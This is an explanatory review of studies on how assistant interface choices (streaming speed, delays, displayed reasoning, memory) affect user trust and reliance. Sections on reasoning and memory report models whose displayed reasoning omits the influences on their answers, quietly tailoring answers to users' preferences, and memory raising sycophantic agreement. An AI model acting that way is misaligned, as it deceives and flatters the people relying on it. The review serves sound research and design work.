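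It is unclear why streaming helped. It may make people think more work went into the text, as with the labour illusion. It may also make the text easier to follow, while people skim a block that appears all at once. Chen and colleagues propose telling half of the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If the effect shrinks for those readers, it came from beliefs about effort. The cause matters for design because understanding the text better may help people judge it, whereas an impression of hard work gives them no evidence about whether it is right.

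The prompts were also unusual. The site could replay an answer only when someone had asked the same thing before, so the ten most common prompts account for 62% of the eligible answers. Many of the prompts were short factual questions or school exercises, and a user with a long, personal question about tax might react differently.

### When streamed answers are slow

Watching an answer unfold may make it more convincing, so Chen and colleagues tested whether a slower stream strengthens the effect. They used 324,029 other compar:IA conversations in which both answers were freshly generated. The median answer took 20 seconds.

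Long answers and hard questions take more time, so simply comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading. The researchers first measured how slow each answer was for its model and length. They then used congestion as a natural experiment. If a model was also slow for other visitors that day, the delay probably wasn't caused by the visitor's question.

Slower answers did not win detectably more votes. When congestion caused the delay, doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points. By comparison, an answer with about 2.7 times as much text won 13.9 points more often.

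Doubling the wait lowered the chance that someone asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23.1%. Nearly all of this drop came from very long waits. The chance hardly changed across the fastest 80% of conversations, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the chance was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth.

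The researchers found a similar downside to slow replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT. They analysed 4,378,514 replies, which took a median of 6 seconds. Because busy hours attracted different users and messages, they compared models in use during the same hour. When congestion made a reply take roughly 2.7 times as long as expected, the chance of another message fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 39.2%. Here, most of the drop appeared between the fastest tenth of replies and the second-fastest tenth.

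The WildChat result comes mainly from GPT-3.5, which is now very old. For GPT-4-class models, the congestion estimate was 1.3 points in the opposite direction, with a standard error of 1.4, so those data don't show clear harm. Follow-up questions also don't measure trust. Someone may stop asking them because the answer was good enough or because they got bored, and a vote between two equally slow answers would not reveal either reason.

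### Delays before the first word

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) changed only the wait before the first word, whereas congestion mostly slowed answers that were already appearing. In the study, 240 Americans completed writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, and each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to begin. The text then streamed at the same speed for everyone. During the wait, participants saw a pulsing cursor but no "thinking" label.

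On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds. Trust in the information, the number of prompts people sent and how often they copied text did not differ significantly.

A wait of 9 seconds made the assistant seem more thoughtful without clearly making it more believable. This helps reconcile the result with Efendić and colleagues' finding that slow algorithms seem less accurate. The tasks also differed, and people may expect a computer to produce a forecast instantly but to need more time for a slogan or career advice. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of task.

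Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 believed the AI was thinking or processing. About one in seven suspected a technical problem, especially after long waits. The experimenters' server was actually holding the text back, which participants could not have known.

### Display speed and unfolding text

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) varied how fast text appeared in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*. They asked 297 people to imagine using an AI writing tool and showed them prewritten passages in five display styles. They matched passages and styles at random, so no style had better text. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

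| Display style | Quality of text | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (160 words a minute) | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Medium (600 words a minute) | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Fast (6,000 words a minute) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Backwards | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Letters in random order | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The medium speed, slightly faster than most people read, got the highest ratings for quality and comfort. Many participants said they had read along. One said that the slow version "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power", which made its answer seem accurate.

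Trust did not differ significantly among the slow, medium and fast versions. But the gap in trust between medium and fast was 0.13, almost as large as the significant gap of 0.14 in quality, so speed could still have a small effect on trust.

The fast version was close to showing the text at once, but its penalty was much smaller than the one on compar:IA. A gap of 0.14 is about 0.17 standard deviations. In a simple signal-detection model, a text with that disadvantage would win about 45% of votes against an otherwise equal one, compared with 29% on compar:IA. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because some people rate more generously than others, which adds variation to ratings but not to side-by-side votes. Even so, changing the display speed in an ordinary product would probably have a smaller effect than it did on compar:IA.

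*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, compared a chat that unfolded gradually, with typing indicators, to the same information shown at once. In the second study, 1,059 people in Germany read about nanoparticles in sunscreen, believing the information came from either a chatbot or a scientist. The unfolding chat seemed more objective, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, although the researchers had expected it to seem less objective because it resembled human conversation. People also rated its source as more trustworthy and its information as more credible, whether they believed that source was a chatbot or a scientist.

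All the information was correct, so the unfolding version moved people's ratings closer to the truth. The experiment can't show whether the unfolding version would have made a false claim about sunscreen equally credible. The static version also had headings, like an article, so some of the difference may come from people trusting a chat more than an article, rather than from the messages appearing gradually.

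### Typing indicators and simulated typing

A typing indicator mainly shows that the system is still working. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, tested related cues with 54 people who talked to characters in virtual reality. The characters took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to reply. Without a cue, the 6.5-second delay made the characters seem less competent than the 1.5-second delay did.

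A loading icon with a sound did not significantly improve any rating. A thinking gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" made the longer delays feel shorter, but it did not make the characters seem significantly more competent. People tolerate silence less in spoken conversation than in text chat, so these delays may matter less in text. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a message such as "Analyzing your request" during a pause raised trust and perceived transparency.

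Some designers go further and imitate a person typing. Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, built a chatbot that paused between words, deleted text and replaced words. The model had finished its answer before any of this began. The software picked random places to edit, inserted a synonym or an unnecessary word, and then corrected it on screen.

Only 11 participants provided usable data. On a five-point scale, they rated the ordinary chatbot 2.45 for human-likeness, the one that only hesitated 1.73, and the one that hesitated and corrected itself 2.91. Six of the 11 liked the self-correcting version best. None of its advantages over the ordinary chatbot was statistically significant. Zhou and Hu suggest that self-correction improved trustworthiness, but trust was not among the eight qualities in their questionnaire.

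A larger experiment might find that these corrections make users trust the assistant more, which would be concerning. Like hesitations added to a voice at random, the corrections don't show which parts of the answer are doubtful. Users who learn to trust an assistant because it seems to check its work will also trust the mistakes it doesn't correct.

### What designers gain and lose

Streaming at the model's own pace is a sensible default for most written answers. Users can start reading early and stop an answer that addresses the wrong question. They also tend to think better of streamed text, but this may include wrong answers, and none of these studies compared how often users accepted right and wrong answers with streaming on and off. Users who start reading early may also act on the first sentence before a later one qualifies it.

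When a very fast model streams 6,000 words a minute, the effect is much like showing the whole answer at once. A designer could slow the display to 600 words a minute, so that a 300-word answer takes 30 seconds instead of 3. This may be more comfortable for readers who want to follow along, but someone looking for one fact could wait up to 27 seconds longer to see it. A button that reveals the rest immediately would help both, and Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman recommend letting users control the speed.

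Showing the answer all at once lets people skim it, compare its parts and find a figure without having to follow moving text. It makes most sense for short answers and for material that people need to see as a whole, such as a table. However, people may think less of a good answer shown this way, which could increase underreliance on an assistant that is nearly always right.

A company that stores answers to save money could replay them at a readable pace. This might remove the penalty, but it would also imitate work that the model isn't doing. Chen and colleagues recommend testing whether a slower display helps users or only raises their opinion of the answer. The company could also test showing the answer at once with a note that it is a saved reply. The note would explain the speed, but it might make people trust the answer less.

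A plain progress message is worth showing during waits of more than a few seconds, because some people otherwise think the system has failed. The message should describe what the assistant is actually doing. Three animated dots suggest that a person is typing, and "Searching the fare rules" is useful only if the assistant is searching them. Showing the assistant's reasoning is a separate decision.

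**Artificial delay** has the weakest case. Increasing the delay from 2 to 9 seconds raised ratings of thoughtfulness by a third of a point and did not significantly change trust. Across a million answers, the extra 7 seconds add up to nearly 2,000 hours of waiting. Like a portrait, the delay is the same for right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing tools might deliberately slow the tools' responses, but warn that users may mistake the delay for careful thought and should know when a company has added it.

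A pause after the answer is easier to justify than one before it, because the user has something to examine while waiting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who rated their trust in an AI above 8 out of 10 had to wait 10 seconds between seeing its recommendation and making a decision. The pause reduced overreliance and made their final decisions more accurate. It would be irritating after every routine answer, so it is best kept for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

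## Choosing whether to show the system's reasoning

Many current models write out a long working text before they answer, and designers have to decide how much of it users see. A product can show only a status line such as "Thinking", a summary of the working text, or the full text. It can also keep the summary or the full text collapsed until the user clicks. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries, while DeepSeek R1 shows the full text.

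A status line gives the user no evidence about whether the answer is right. A summary or the full text of the reasoning might, because the user may spot a mistake in it. But showing the reasoning also makes the answer look carefully considered, whether or not it is right.

### Unfaithful reasoning

Displayed reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Fluent, sensible reasoning can still be unfaithful. Researchers test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

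Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, each model acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both now old models. The figures depend on who or what does the judging, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

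In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a test that is closer to how people use assistants. They gave 15 open-weight models questions along with cues about the user's preferences, such as political views. Some cues stated the preference outright, while others implied it, for example through emails or browsing history. The cue came either in the user's message or from a tool the model had apparently used.

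For all 15 models, when an answer followed the user's preference, the reasoning was less likely to include a decision to tailor the answer if the cue to that preference was only implied or came from a tool. The share of answers that followed the preference without such a decision in the reasoning was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tools. An assistant that searches a user's email may therefore tell them what they want to hear without showing this in its reasoning.

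These researchers planted the influences, so their figures don't show how often everyday reasoning is unfaithful. Faithfulness matters less when the user can check every step. If each line of a calculation is right, the result is right, however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to know why the assistant recommended one product over another, because the assistant's explanation is their only evidence.

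### Thinking displays and confident rationales

A thinking display can raise trust even if it contains no reasoning about the answer. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had brought up difficult feelings. The chatbot replied to each with a short suggestion. Two of the three groups first saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds, with text that stressed expert knowledge for one group and empathy for the other. The researchers generated this text separately from the suggestions, and used the same instructions for all three groups' suggestions.

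On a 100-point scale of "understanding and trust", the average score was 61.7 without the pane, 65.4 with the empathetic text and 71.6 with the expert text. Only the expert text made a significant difference, about 0.4 standard deviations. Claiming to use expert knowledge therefore raised the score, although the advice had not been improved.

The score is a loose measure of trust, because three of its four questions were about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs or intentions. The group without the pane also had no five-second wait, so the delay may explain some of the difference. Ratings of competence did not change significantly, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone followed the advice. Some people were also disappointed because the pane led them to expect better advice than they got, and one complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

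Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested rationales, which are step-by-step justifications shown with an answer. They gave 68 people answers to factual questions and varied whether the rationale was sound. People accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% with flawed ones. One flawed rationale placed Miami in California but still concluded, correctly, that it is not on the West Coast. Rejecting that answer would be a mistake, so noticing a flaw can increase underreliance, where people reject correct answers. A flaw in the reasoning is a good reason to check an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

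Some rationales ended with a sentence about certainty. People accepted 96% of answers when that sentence sounded certain, 84% when it sounded hesitant and 91% when there was none. The researchers added these sentences to both valid and flawed rationales, so they didn't indicate which rationales were valid.

Acceptance did not differ significantly between showing the rationale with the answer (89%), after a short delay (95%) and only on request (88%). But with only about 23 people per format, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

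### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to very hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers. The table includes the sensitivity measure $d'$, calculated from the published acceptance rates.

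| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 0.57 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 0.54 |

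In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large as with the two-sided argument. They seem to have become both better at judging answers and more lenient, and the two effects cancelled out for wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided argument helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast.

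Even that is uncertain because each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, giving the 15-point improvement in the gap from full reasoning a standard error of about 10 points. The experiment also used DeepSeek R1's reasoning and summaries by GPT-4o-mini, so it did not test the summaries that current products show.

People judged answers less accurately when they called the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they called the reasoning unhelpful.

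In another experiment, showing the AI's reasoning led people to accept more of its answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's verdict was right 80% of the time. Adding written reasoning to the verdict raised acceptance of wrong verdicts from 66.0% to 75.0% among tutors and from 75.5% to 79.7% among the others.

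The accuracy figures imply that acceptance of right verdicts rose less, from about 79% to 85% among tutors and from 87% to 88% among the others. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, but people took about 10 to 12 seconds per judgement instead of 6 or 7. Mishra and colleagues likewise found that explaining the AI's used-car verdicts made people follow them more often, whether the verdicts were right or wrong.

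The results may differ because the tasks do. Readers can test at least some of the steps in a physics solution, whereas an explanation of why some praise is effective may only restate the verdict in more words.

### Mistakes that users can and cannot find

Displayed reasoning can help users tell right answers from wrong ones if they can find the faulty step, and if checking takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. Suppose $w$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $q$ is the chance that a check finds the mistake, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and $k$ is the cost of checking. Ignoring false alarms, a check is worthwhile if

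$$w\,q\,L > k$$

Showing the steps can make an answer easier to check (lower $k$) and make a check more likely to catch a mistake (higher $q$). But if nothing on the screen could reveal the mistake, $q$ is zero and even a very easy check wastes time.

For example, a passenger wants to return two train tickets that cost £46 each. The assistant shows its working: the passenger paid £92 and the railway charges a £10 fee per ticket, so the refund is £92 − £20 = £62. The passenger can redo the subtraction in a few seconds and get £72. If one answer in 20 has an error like this that would cost the passenger £10, each check is worth 50p on average.

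Now suppose the assistant subtracts correctly and answers £72, but it invented the £10 fee. The real fee is £25 per ticket, so the refund is £42. Nothing in the reasoning reveals this, so a passenger who redoes the sum gets £72 again and may become more confident in the wrong answer.

The same display can therefore help or harm, depending on which mistakes the assistant makes. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong, and a passenger who sees no reasoning accepts 70% of all answers. With reasoning, the passenger catches every arithmetic slip but accepts 90% of everything else. The number of wrong answers accepted then falls from 7 to 0 if all 10 mistakes are slips, but rises to 9 if all 10 are invented fees. In this example, showing the reasoning reduces overreliance only if more than about 22% of the mistakes are slips.

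People can be very good at finding mistakes that are visible in the text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with one planted error. The error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time. When the reasoning set out a plan before carrying it out, they found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time, although slightly more people preferred that format (26%, versus 22% for plain steps).

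The study asked people to find errors, which chatbot users may not think to do. People also saw errors in 7.7% of the sound plain-step examples and 19.2% of the sound plan-first ones. Each figure is based on about 25 responses, so the difference is about three people.

Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people each to read an AI's reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture and text. People flagged an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66.3% where it invented a detail and 39.4% where it left out an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of sound examples, so some of the correct flags were probably guesses. Readers could check invented details against the picture and text, whereas the train passenger has no fare rules to look at.

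Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models, affecting roughly 56–68% of examples. Confident wording lowered error detection to 40.5%, from 47.0% with neutral wording. People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 from people who read sound reasoning. People who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99.

### Choosing a default

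**Hiding the reasoning behind a status line** makes sense when users can't realistically check it, as with many questions about unfamiliar facts. Like any progress message, the line has to be true, because "Consulting expert research" could raise trust the way Cox and colleagues' pane did, even if the system consults no research.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't make users careful. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only answers still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Hiding the reasoning can also conceal useful information. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that hides the full reasoning from ordinary users should still make it available to people who audit the product.

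Summaries of the reasoning are quicker to read, but there is little evidence that they help people judge answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, summaries led to a smaller improvement than the full text, and that improvement could be due to chance. Summaries leave out steps by design, and readers notice missing steps least. A summary could also omit the one sentence showing that a hint influenced the answer.

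Showing the system's full reasoning by default is most useful to people who can check it, such as programmers or engineers reviewing a calculation. For everyone else, it is a lot to read, and only 56.5% of responses in Palod and colleagues' experiment rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

A **collapsed display** is a reasonable compromise for a general assistant because it keeps the reasoning available without showing persuasive text to every user. But users who already trust a wrong answer have little reason to open the display, so the answer itself should include the few steps that users can check. The refund answer could show the ticket prices, the fee and the subtraction, with a note that the fee comes from the railway's rules and needs checking there.

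For serious decisions, designers could also try showing arguments for and against the answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw both. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing a system's separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means for the system's reliability. Tests of these displays should include invented facts and missing steps as well as arithmetic slips, because testing only arithmetic slips would make showing the reasoning look safer than it is.

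## Choosing what the system remembers

An assistant with memory can use something a person mentioned in March to answer a question in June. This can affect calibration in two ways. The assistant may seem more attentive or competent, as it might with a friendlier voice, and its answers may change because the model has more information. A test may need to measure both effects.

### How memory works

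When an assistant "remembers" someone, software has saved information from earlier conversations and adds some of it to the model's context, the text the model receives along with the new question. The model itself does not change. The saved material may be a list of facts, such as that the user is vegetarian, or a summary of past conversations that the software keeps rewriting.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of memory, an older list of separate memories and an "improved" version that continually updates a broader summary. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for personal details only when they seem likely to improve the response, so a user can't assume that a particular answer did or didn't use them.

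The help page lists the memory controls but not whether a new personal account starts with them on. BGR reported that, in an earlier version, saved memories were on by default everywhere except the EU, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s memory explained* told paying users in 2025 that memory might already be on. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data, OpenAI leaves improved memory off unless an administrator makes it available. Claude and Gemini can also tailor answers to stored personal information. Because these settings vary by plan and region, and few users are likely to change them, anyone judging a product should check the defaults in a new account of the kind its users have.

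### Google DeepMind's five-day trial

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether memory makes people rely on an AI too much. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received a summary of the earlier sessions. A second group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality. The third group's chatbot started each day with neither.

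After the last session, everyone tried to list 20 unusual uses for a paperclip. The researchers promised 10 cents for each plausible use and another $2 if all 20 were plausible, though they later paid everyone in full. Participants could open a panel of 20 AI suggestions and copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as scratching lottery tickets or resetting a router, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

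Every group saw the same suggestions, so memory could not affect their quality. Any difference between groups had to come from how people treated the suggestions. The table shows how many more suggestions each group accepted than the group without personalisation, with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | Plausible suggestions (of 10) | Impossible suggestions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past sessions | +0.48 (0.22) | +0.12 (0.20) |
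| Questionnaire profile | +0.28 (0.22) | +0.17 (0.20) |

Memory did not lead users to accept detectably more impossible suggestions (d = 0.05, where d is a difference in standard deviations). The data are consistent with users accepting anywhere from about 0.3 fewer to 0.5 more of these suggestions out of ten, so a large increase in overreliance is unlikely, at least on this task.

People using a system with memory accepted more plausible suggestions (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). If the result is real, memory reduced underreliance. But the finding was exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct it for the number of effects they tested. Their models had 71 terms across 16 outcomes, and about two of the 71 terms would have a p-value this low even if nothing had any effect. The result also doesn't show that memory helped people tell plausible suggestions from impossible ones. Acceptance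 rose by 4.8 percentage points for plausible suggestions and 1.2 for impossible ones, and the difference of 3.6 points has a standard error of about 3 if the two counts vary independently.

The task also counts some possible uses as "impossible". A magnetised steel paperclip works as a compass needle, and people pick simple locks with paperclips, so a participant who accepted those suggestions was not necessarily relying on the AI too much.

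Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose in every group, by about 0.14 points a session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the fifth. Ratings of usefulness and closeness rose by similar amounts, while ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. Memory did not detectably speed up any of the increases. Familiarity therefore seems to have raised people's opinion of the chatbot whether or not it remembered them, although the topic changed each day and later topics may have suited it better.

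If a product team launches memory and surveys users a month later, it will probably find that they think the assistant has become more competent, but they might have thought so even without memory. To isolate the effect of memory, the team would need to compare them with people who have used the product for just as long without it.

Another result shows how easily researchers can mistake something else for an effect of memory. After the first session, people in the memory group said they were less likely to take the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalisation. The chatbot had nothing to remember yet, but its instructions already told it how to personalise its replies, and that wording may have put people off.

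The trial covered one kind of conversation, lasted five days and measured reliance once, with a task unrelated to what people had been discussing. Someone who has come to trust a chatbot about their marriage may not extend that trust to a task about paperclips, but they might still follow its next piece of advice about their marriage too readily, which the trial did not test.

### Four weeks with memory

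*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers assigned half of the participants an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They also varied how strongly the AI tried to build a relationship, and whether people discussed personal matters or government policy.

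People clearly noticed when the AI had memory. They rated how much it seemed to remember previous conversations at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI, but it did make the AI seem slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points) and slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (by 3.0 points).

The subject of conversation had a larger effect on reliance. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy on a scale measuring whether they had acted on the AI's advice and wished they could consult it between sessions. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. But they rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. Reliance was self-reported, and Kirk and colleagues did not score whether the advice was right, so some of the reliance may have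 been well placed.

### Personal details as a way to persuade

Memory also lets an assistant build an argument around the user. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) separated this from matching the user's preferred style. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. The AI matched its tone to some people's personalities and framed its arguments around other people's circumstances and values, while keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same.

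Matching the tone did not reliably change people's rankings. With the personal framing, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and they tended to move towards the AI's recommendation. That 24-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But ratings of the AI's correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness did not change detectably.

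*Personalized to Persuade* found nearly the opposite. 407 people read an expert recommendation to set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city, and GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. The neutral, impersonal version was the most persuasive. Explaining the arguments through the person's job or hobbies made the AI less persuasive, as did adding greetings, praise and emojis, but combining the personalized explanations with the friendly style restored its influence. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, and the rate did not differ detectably between versions.

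The results may disagree because the personal details were of different kinds. A person's values and finances affect which stock suits them, but a fondness for cycling is irrelevant to a flood barrier. The assistant in the flood experiment also said it was explaining things "based on your background", which could seem forced. If relevance explains the disagreement, memory is most persuasive when the remembered facts are relevant, which is also when using them is most legitimate.

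By design, neither experiment had a correct answer, so they show that personal details can change decisions, but not whether people became more likely to accept wrong advice, right advice or both. The question matters more now that ChatGPT's personal finance feature, launched in June 2026, can save "financial memories".

### When memory changes the answer

Memory can affect how reliable an assistant is, as well as how people respond to it. It helps when the right answer depends on the user. A passenger with a railcard may be due a different refund from one without, and an assistant that remembers the railcard can get this right without asking. But if the railcard has expired and the assistant still remembers it as valid, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

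A less obvious risk is sycophancy, or agreeing with the user when the facts don't support it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta with 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional person. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. An automated grader judged whether the model had endorsed a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The grader matched human labels about 92% and 93% of the time on two sets of examples.

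Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, from roughly 22% to 29%. The increase appeared in all 14 models and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The effect was no smaller when the stakes were high.

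Adding a long past conversation with the fictional person, without a profile, also raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, as did a conversation with a different fictional person. A conversation of the same length about maths, science and coding slightly lowered it. When a long conversation separated the profile from the question, the total increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

Earlier evidence is less consistent. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Shomik Jain and colleagues found that information about the user was associated with more agreement in every model tested except GPT 5.1. For Llama 4 Scout, past interactions were associated with a 25% increase in agreement, while memory profiles made no significant difference. In some models, made-up interactions had about the same effect as real ones, which suggests that almost any earlier conversation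 could make those models more agreeable. Designers can't assume that a result for one model or one kind of memory will hold for another.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote their messages to provoke agreement, so agreement is probably less common in everyday use. The people were fictional, and what a system remembers about a real user is patchier than a written profile. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since. Still, the direction of the effect is a good reason for a product team to test its own model.

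A made-up example shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose users send an assistant 100 messages that each contain a mistaken belief. The assistant wrongly agrees with 22 of them without memory and 29 with memory. Users accept 90% of these wrong answers in both cases. The rate of overreliance is the same, but with memory users accept about 26 wrong answers instead of 20 because the assistant gives more of them.

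A study that shows both groups the same prepared answers, as in the paperclip task, cannot detect this. The measures of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot detect it either, because they leave out cases where the AI agrees with the user. Users have trouble noticing it themselves because agreement tends to make them more confident, as it did in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment.

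*OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, distinguishes sycophancy about facts and values from sycophancy about memory, in which the model agrees that the user told it something they never did. For example, a passenger might write to a railway's assistant, "As I mentioned last week, I bought the flexible fare," when they sent no such message. If the assistant confirms this, it could promise a refund that the railway will refuse.

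A team can test these effects by asking the same questions with memory on and off and scoring the answers before any user sees them. It should score answers that depend on personal facts separately, because better answers about railcards could otherwise hide worse answers to people who are wrong about the fare rules.

### Whether experience corrects trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is by using it. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants ended up with the AI's answer to the fifth question.

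| Experiment | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| First, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Second, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Third, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Third, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Feedback meant telling people the correct answer after each conversation. Without it, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The third experiment found a 10-point difference, but that could easily be chance. People resisted some of the false claims at the time, especially on questions where they were confident, but they didn't become warier of the AI afterwards. In the second experiment, they rated the unreliable AI as wrong more often than the reliable one, yet followed it just as readily.

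Reliance generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This fits the Google DeepMind trial, in which nobody learned whether the relationship advice was right and ratings of competence kept rising.

The third experiment shows a limit of feedback. Participants had already answered its last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. After four rounds of feedback showing that the AI was right, 67% of people gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who got no feedback. The feedback was accurate, but it made people easier to mislead when the AI was wrong. If an assistant is usually right, feedback may improve trust in general and still leave users unable to spot the occasional wrong answer.

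The experiments are harsher than ordinary use because the researchers told the models to persuade people of false answers. They are also short, with five conversations of about a minute each in the first experiment.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a longer sequence of 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment came with a score for the risk of melanoma, a score for how dependable the assessment was, and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy, but never learned the diagnosis. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but they could not fit reliable models of how it changed over the 15 cases, so it may still have improved.

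They also report that the set of cases a person saw mattered much more for calibration than what the researchers had told them beforehand. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's trust and benchmarks such as the AI's accuracy on the cases they saw. Someone who trusted every assessment at 70% would look well calibrated on one set of cases and badly calibrated on another without having learned anything. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in that distance but only 6% of the variation in trust itself, and the 6% figure is the better guide to what people noticed.

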